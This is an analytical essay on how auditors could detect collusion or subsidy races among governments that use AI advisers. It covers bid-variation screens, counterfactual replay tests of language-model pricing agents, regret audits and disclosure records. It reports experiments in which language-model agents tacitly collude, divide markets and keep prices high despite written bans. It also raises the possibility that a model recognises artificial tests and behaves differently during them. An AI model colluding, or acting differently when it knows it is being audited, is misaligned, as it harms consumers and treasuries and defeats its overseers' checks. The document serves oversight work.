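Competition authorities use screens, statistical tests that flag outcomes competition would rarely produce, to look for cartels. One common screen measures how much bids vary. Competing bidders have different costs, and those costs change, so their bids usually vary. Cartel members who have settled on a price tend to stay close to it, because any change means renegotiating.

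The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. It is 0.29 if four states offer 40, 62, 75 and 95 for a plant, and 0.07 if they offer 18, 20, 20 and 22.

Fierce bidding can also produce offers as close together as those in the suspicious-looking second set. If a plant is worth 100 to every state, open competition pushes all the offers towards 100. States that rely on one model's estimate of the plant's value would also make similar offers, even if none of them feared retaliation. An investigator has to look at the level of the offers as well as their spread.

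Other screens are based on timing and on who wins. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used several of them to police simulated markets run by language models. One flagged firms that changed their output in the same direction from one round to the next. A similar screen would have flagged the data-centre repeals of 2026, although shared pressures explain those better than coordination does. Two others flagged markets in which each firm had concentrated on a different product. Among governments, the equivalent would be one state winning all the car plants and its neighbour all the chip factories, although a state full of car-parts suppliers might win the car plants without any coordination.

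### Comparing offers with what a plant is worth

A stronger screen would compare each state's offer with an estimate of what the plant was worth to that state. An auditor could fit Slattery's auction model to deals made before governments used AI advisers, then use it to estimate how much each contender in a new contest would be willing to pay.

The numbers in this example are invented. Three states compete for a plant, the firm likes their sites equally, and the auditor's estimates could be wrong by a quarter in either direction.

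| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the plant | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Range allowing for error | 75 to 125 | 68 to 113 | 45 to 75 |
| Final offers expected under competition | about 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Offers that suggest restraint | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Offers that suggest a race | 140 | 135 | 60 |

The losing offers are more informative than the winning one. A winner can stop as soon as its last rival drops out, so its offer may be competitive even if it is well below the plant's value. A loser that is competing fully should keep bidding until it reaches its own limit, so State B's offer of 24 is a clearer sign of restraint than State A's 25.

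Slattery's model treats a losing state's last offer as the most it would have bid. If states were already holding back before they had AI advice, the model would underestimate how much they valued winning. The screen is therefore better at detecting a change in behaviour after AI advice arrived than at showing whether bidding was competitive before.

It can also give the wrong result for a race. A governor who counts only half of each dollar spent as a cost would bid far above what a plant is worth to residents, with or without an AI adviser. Offers can also rise a long way without leaving the range. If State B used to stop at half the plant's estimated value and now bids the full value, competition has become much more intense, although no single offer looks excessive.

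Even a large change takes time to detect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that runner-up offers average 100 per cent of estimated value under competition, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and that AI advice cuts the average to 70 per cent. An auditor would need about eight such offers to distinguish the drop from chance. In Slattery's data, the average state came second about eight times in 16 years. Ten states that adopted advisers at the same time would provide eight runner-up offers in less than two years, so an auditor who could pool their records would have a much better chance of detecting the drop.

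### Testing the adviser

An auditor can also test an AI adviser by replaying a contest with one change. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* describes such a test for models that set prices. The researchers copied the market and cut one seller's price for a single round in the copy. They used the same random draws in both versions so that any difference would come from the price cut.

The test distinguished between sellers that charged similar prices. The researchers had trained some models against a rival that copied their prices, and others against a rival that often undercut them. When each model later played a copy of itself, both kinds usually charged about twice their cost. The models trained against the copying rival ignored a price cut, so undercutting them was profitable. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, and whether undercutting them was profitable depended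 on the size of the cut. A 10 per cent cut lost money in four of nine training runs, and a cut of about 16 per cent lost money in seven.

A government's adviser could face a similar test. Suppose two states have each been offering no more than 10 for plants worth 100, and the rival then offers 20. If the adviser expects the rival to offer 20 again, its best offer for the next plant is 21, which would gain 79. Offering 95 would gain only 5, so recommending it would look like costly retaliation, especially if the adviser went back to 10 a few plants later.

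An auditor needs a baseline for judging how a model responds to a rival's price cut, because even a seller that cared only about current profit would have followed the cut by 29 to 44 per cent of its size in the pricing test. The researchers also ran the test on models they had told to punish, to check that it could detect punishment. They then multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should make no difference to a strategy. This moved prices relative to the competitive level in six of seven tests of open models, which suggests that those models were anchoring on particular numbers.

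Commercial models' answers are harder to reproduce exactly. When the researchers ran two copies without any price cut, the answers matched 94 to 98 per cent of the time for models on the researchers' own computers, but only 23 to 45 per cent for models reached through OpenAI's service. An auditor without a private copy of the adviser would need many more runs.

An auditor can't confirm or rule out coordination just by checking whether an adviser recommends retaliation and then a return to restraint. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found that most language-model pricing strategies resembled permanent retaliation, so an adviser could deter a rival without ever recommending a return to restraint. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes the opposite problem. Earlier research had shown that programs can cut prices after a rival does, and then raise them again, without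 following any punishment scheme. To rule this out, an auditor would have to test every possible departure from the programs' usual pricing. Researchers did that with two possible prices, but 15 prices create too many combinations to test.

Restraint also doesn't always follow when an adviser is willing to retaliate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

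#### Changing the horizon and the rival

The auditor could also change the stated horizon. An adviser that recommends 10 when more plants are likely, and close to 100 when this plant is the last, is behaving as repeated-game theory predicts. The models that Keppo and colleagues tested responded to the horizon, but those in *CoopEval* hardly did. An adviser that recommends 10 whatever the horizon could save a state just as much money.

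Officials may not mention a time horizon. Yao and colleagues found that models not given one wavered between short-term and long-term play, and that the result depended heavily on the model. An audit should therefore include the instructions officials used.

Replacing the rival's model can show whether an adviser's restraint depends on a particular partner. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) confirms Calvano and colleagues' finding that pricing programs largely stop colluding when given new partners. If an adviser's restraint disappeared after the swap, the two advisers had probably adapted to each other. Restraint that survived several swaps more likely came from the adviser's training or instructions, and a rule requiring different vendors would do little to remove it. One swap is not enough, because some combinations of models colluded more than others in *Who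 Leads and Who Collects*.

Laboratory tests may also miss what an adviser does in real use. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognized official tests and reduced the car's emissions during them. A language model might likewise recognize an artificial contest, so an auditor should include files from real deals. Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that a model can describe its reasoning accurately and still keep prices above the competitive level.

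### Auditing regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that uses a seller's records and needs no access to the program itself. It measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative:

regret = average profit with the best replacements − average actual profit

A seller's regret is the extra profit it could have made by replacing its prices according to a fixed rule, such as charging 9 wherever it charged 10. A seller with almost no regret was already making its best response to the market, which counts as competing whatever its rivals did. A seller that repeatedly passed up profitable price cuts has high regret.

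In the plant contest, a state that stops at 10 gains 45 per plant on average if its rival does the same. If it had replaced every 10 with 11, it would have gained 89. Its regret is 44 per plant, so it would fail.

The audit checks each price separately because a seller with good information about its customers can use it to hide collusion. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that can recognize customers who will not pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. The seller would have earned less by undercutting its rival with one price for everybody, so it would pass a weaker audit that only compared its earnings with what a single price would have earned. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, which the full audit detects.

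Similar prices don't count against a seller in this audit. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because more people want rooms, and each may still be charging its most profitable price given what the others charge. Similarly, the audit wouldn't count it against states if they all cut their offers because a plant had become less valuable to each of them.

#### How much data would it take?

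For each round, the auditor needs the price the seller charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability its program gave to every possible price. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the seller's costs. In the original version of the audit, the program must try every price occasionally, because otherwise the records don't show what the alternatives would have earned. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop that requirement and assume the worst about prices the seller never tried.

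The original paper gives a number of rounds that is enough for a reliable result:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × highest price / margin of error)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted chance of a wrong result, and π is the lowest probability that the program gives to any price. Suppose a state chooses among ten possible offers and tries each at least 2 per cent of the time. With a margin of error of a tenth of the highest offer and a 5 per cent chance of a wrong result, the formula requires more than 430 million contests. With only two possible offers, chosen by tossing a coin, it still requires about 36,500.

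These are worst-case figures. An auditor with both states' files would know what the rival had offered and could work out most of the alternatives directly. The firm's preference for one site over another would still be uncertain, and no pair of states will ever produce enough contests to average out that uncertainty.

The audit also depends on how much the auditor thinks a plant is worth to the state. A state that values plants at 12 gains 1 on average by offering either 10 or 11, so it has no regret. An auditor who accepted any value from 12 to 100 would therefore have to pass a state that actually valued plants at 100. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in pricing audits. Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs to within a narrow range, but passed when the accepted range extended far above the true cost.

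A failed audit is also ambiguous. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that the method flags sellers that have learned strategies such as tit-for-tat, but also sellers whose programs make statistical mistakes.

For governments, the more serious problem is that a race to the bottom would pass a regret audit. Each state in a race is already making its best reply to the others, so it has no regret. If Ferrari and Ossa are right that American subsidies are about a tenth of what best replies would imply, many states would fail the audit today, even without AI advice, and could pass only by offering much larger subsidies. A regret audit could help detect restraint, but requiring every government to pass one would push them into a subsidy war.

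### What has curbed collusion in experiments?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could stop language models from colluding. Two models each ran a firm and chose how much of two products to make. They often divided the market, with each firm concentrating on one product. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played against copies of themselves and against each other, for 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

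One set had no rules against collusion. In another, each model's instructions banned it. In the third, a separate program enforced public rules by checking for fixed statistical signs of collusion and responding with warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspension from the market. Firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing.

| Rules | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
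|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% of runs | 50.0% of runs |
| Written ban only | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Public rules with enforcement | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had little effect overall, and paired copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, so the existence of the rules was seldom enough. The measured reduction may also overstate the rules' effect, because the program penalized some of the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. The models may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder.

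*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compared other remedies in a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. On its scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Sellers told to avoid anything that undermined profitability scored 0.569. A warning that the market was being monitored lowered the score to 0.242, and a hidden penalty that grew with the overcharge lowered it to 0.080. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around the competitive level lowered it to −0.367.

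Each condition had only seven runs, and the third seller would have lowered prices even in a competitive market. But the instructions affected the sellers at least as much as some of the remedies did. When the instructions encouraged aggressive experiments and pointed out that lower prices usually sell more, the sellers scored −0.166 with no remedy. A government could change its adviser's behaviour just as much by rewriting a sentence or two of its instructions, and an auditor who saw only the offers would not know about the edit.

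Penalties would be hard to apply to governments. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' framework, a penalty deters collusion if the penalty times the chance of detection is at least equal to the gain. Holding back earns each state 45 per plant in the simple contest, so with a one-in-four chance of detection the penalty would have to be at least 180. With so few deals, the chance of detection might be much lower. Someone would also have to decide which offers to penalize, because fining low offers would protect the firm's subsidy and fining high offers would protect the treasury.

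### What records would an auditor need?

Most of these tests depend on records that governments rarely publish and may not keep. An auditor would need the adviser's exact version and full instructions, including the goal and planning horizon it was given. The records should also show what information the adviser had about rival offers, what it recommended and what the official decided. They should include every offer the government made, including those in contests it lost.

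The file should also include the options the adviser rejected. If an adviser estimated that 11 would win the plant and still recommended 10, the auditor can test that choice by changing the time horizon or the rival. If the adviser never considered 11, a mistake is more likely. Someone would also have to keep a working copy of the model, since providers withdraw old versions.

Existing disclosure rules cover only some of the information needed to detect coordination or a race driven by AI advice. In the United States, Statement 77 of the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting rules for state and local governments, covers tax breaks that a government grants by agreement. The European Union has a public register of state aid. Britain and the Netherlands publish registers of algorithms that public bodies use.

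| Record | US accounting rule | EU aid register | Algorithm registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies given | Tax revenue lost each year, usually by programme | Recipient and amount for most awards above €100,000, with tax aid in bands | No |
| Losing offers | No | No | No |
| AI tool in use | No | No | Purpose and general description |
| Full instructions and individual recommendations | No | No | No |
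| Options that officials rejected | No | No | No |

The EU register is the most useful of the three for screening because it identifies individual recipients. The American rule lets a government combine many deals into one figure without naming the firms. An algorithm register can show that two governments use the same supplier. The British record for Redbox, for example, shows that the tool used a Claude model. But such a register doesn't show what a tool recommended on a given day.

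Publishing all these records immediately would make a truce easier to police, so an auditor could have access from the start while the public saw the full files after a delay. The delay would have to be long, because states that compete every five years could still use last year's offer to plan the next contest. A government could also keep a log like the one in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, where the program could add entries but not change old ones, and a digital fingerprint identified the exact rules in force. Nobody could then rewrite the instructions after an investigation began.

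### Who could inspect several governments at once?

An auditor in one state sees only that state's side of a contest with another. The European Commission is better placed because it already reviews large subsidies from all member states and can demand information about them. It could ask whether an AI system helped to set an offer, although a government that decides not to offer a subsidy has nothing to report.

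No American body routinely collects the losing offers from every state. State auditors could agree to run the same tests and share the results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, could examine contests that involve federal money. If rival states used the same vendor, antitrust investigators or a court-appointed monitor like the one in the RealPage settlement could compare the advice the vendor gave each client.

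States could require a firm to give an auditor every offer it received as a condition of its subsidy. This would supply the losing bids that the other sources lack. The auditor would have to check these offers against the losing states' files, because a firm that exaggerated rival offers during the bidding would have good reason to do so again afterwards.
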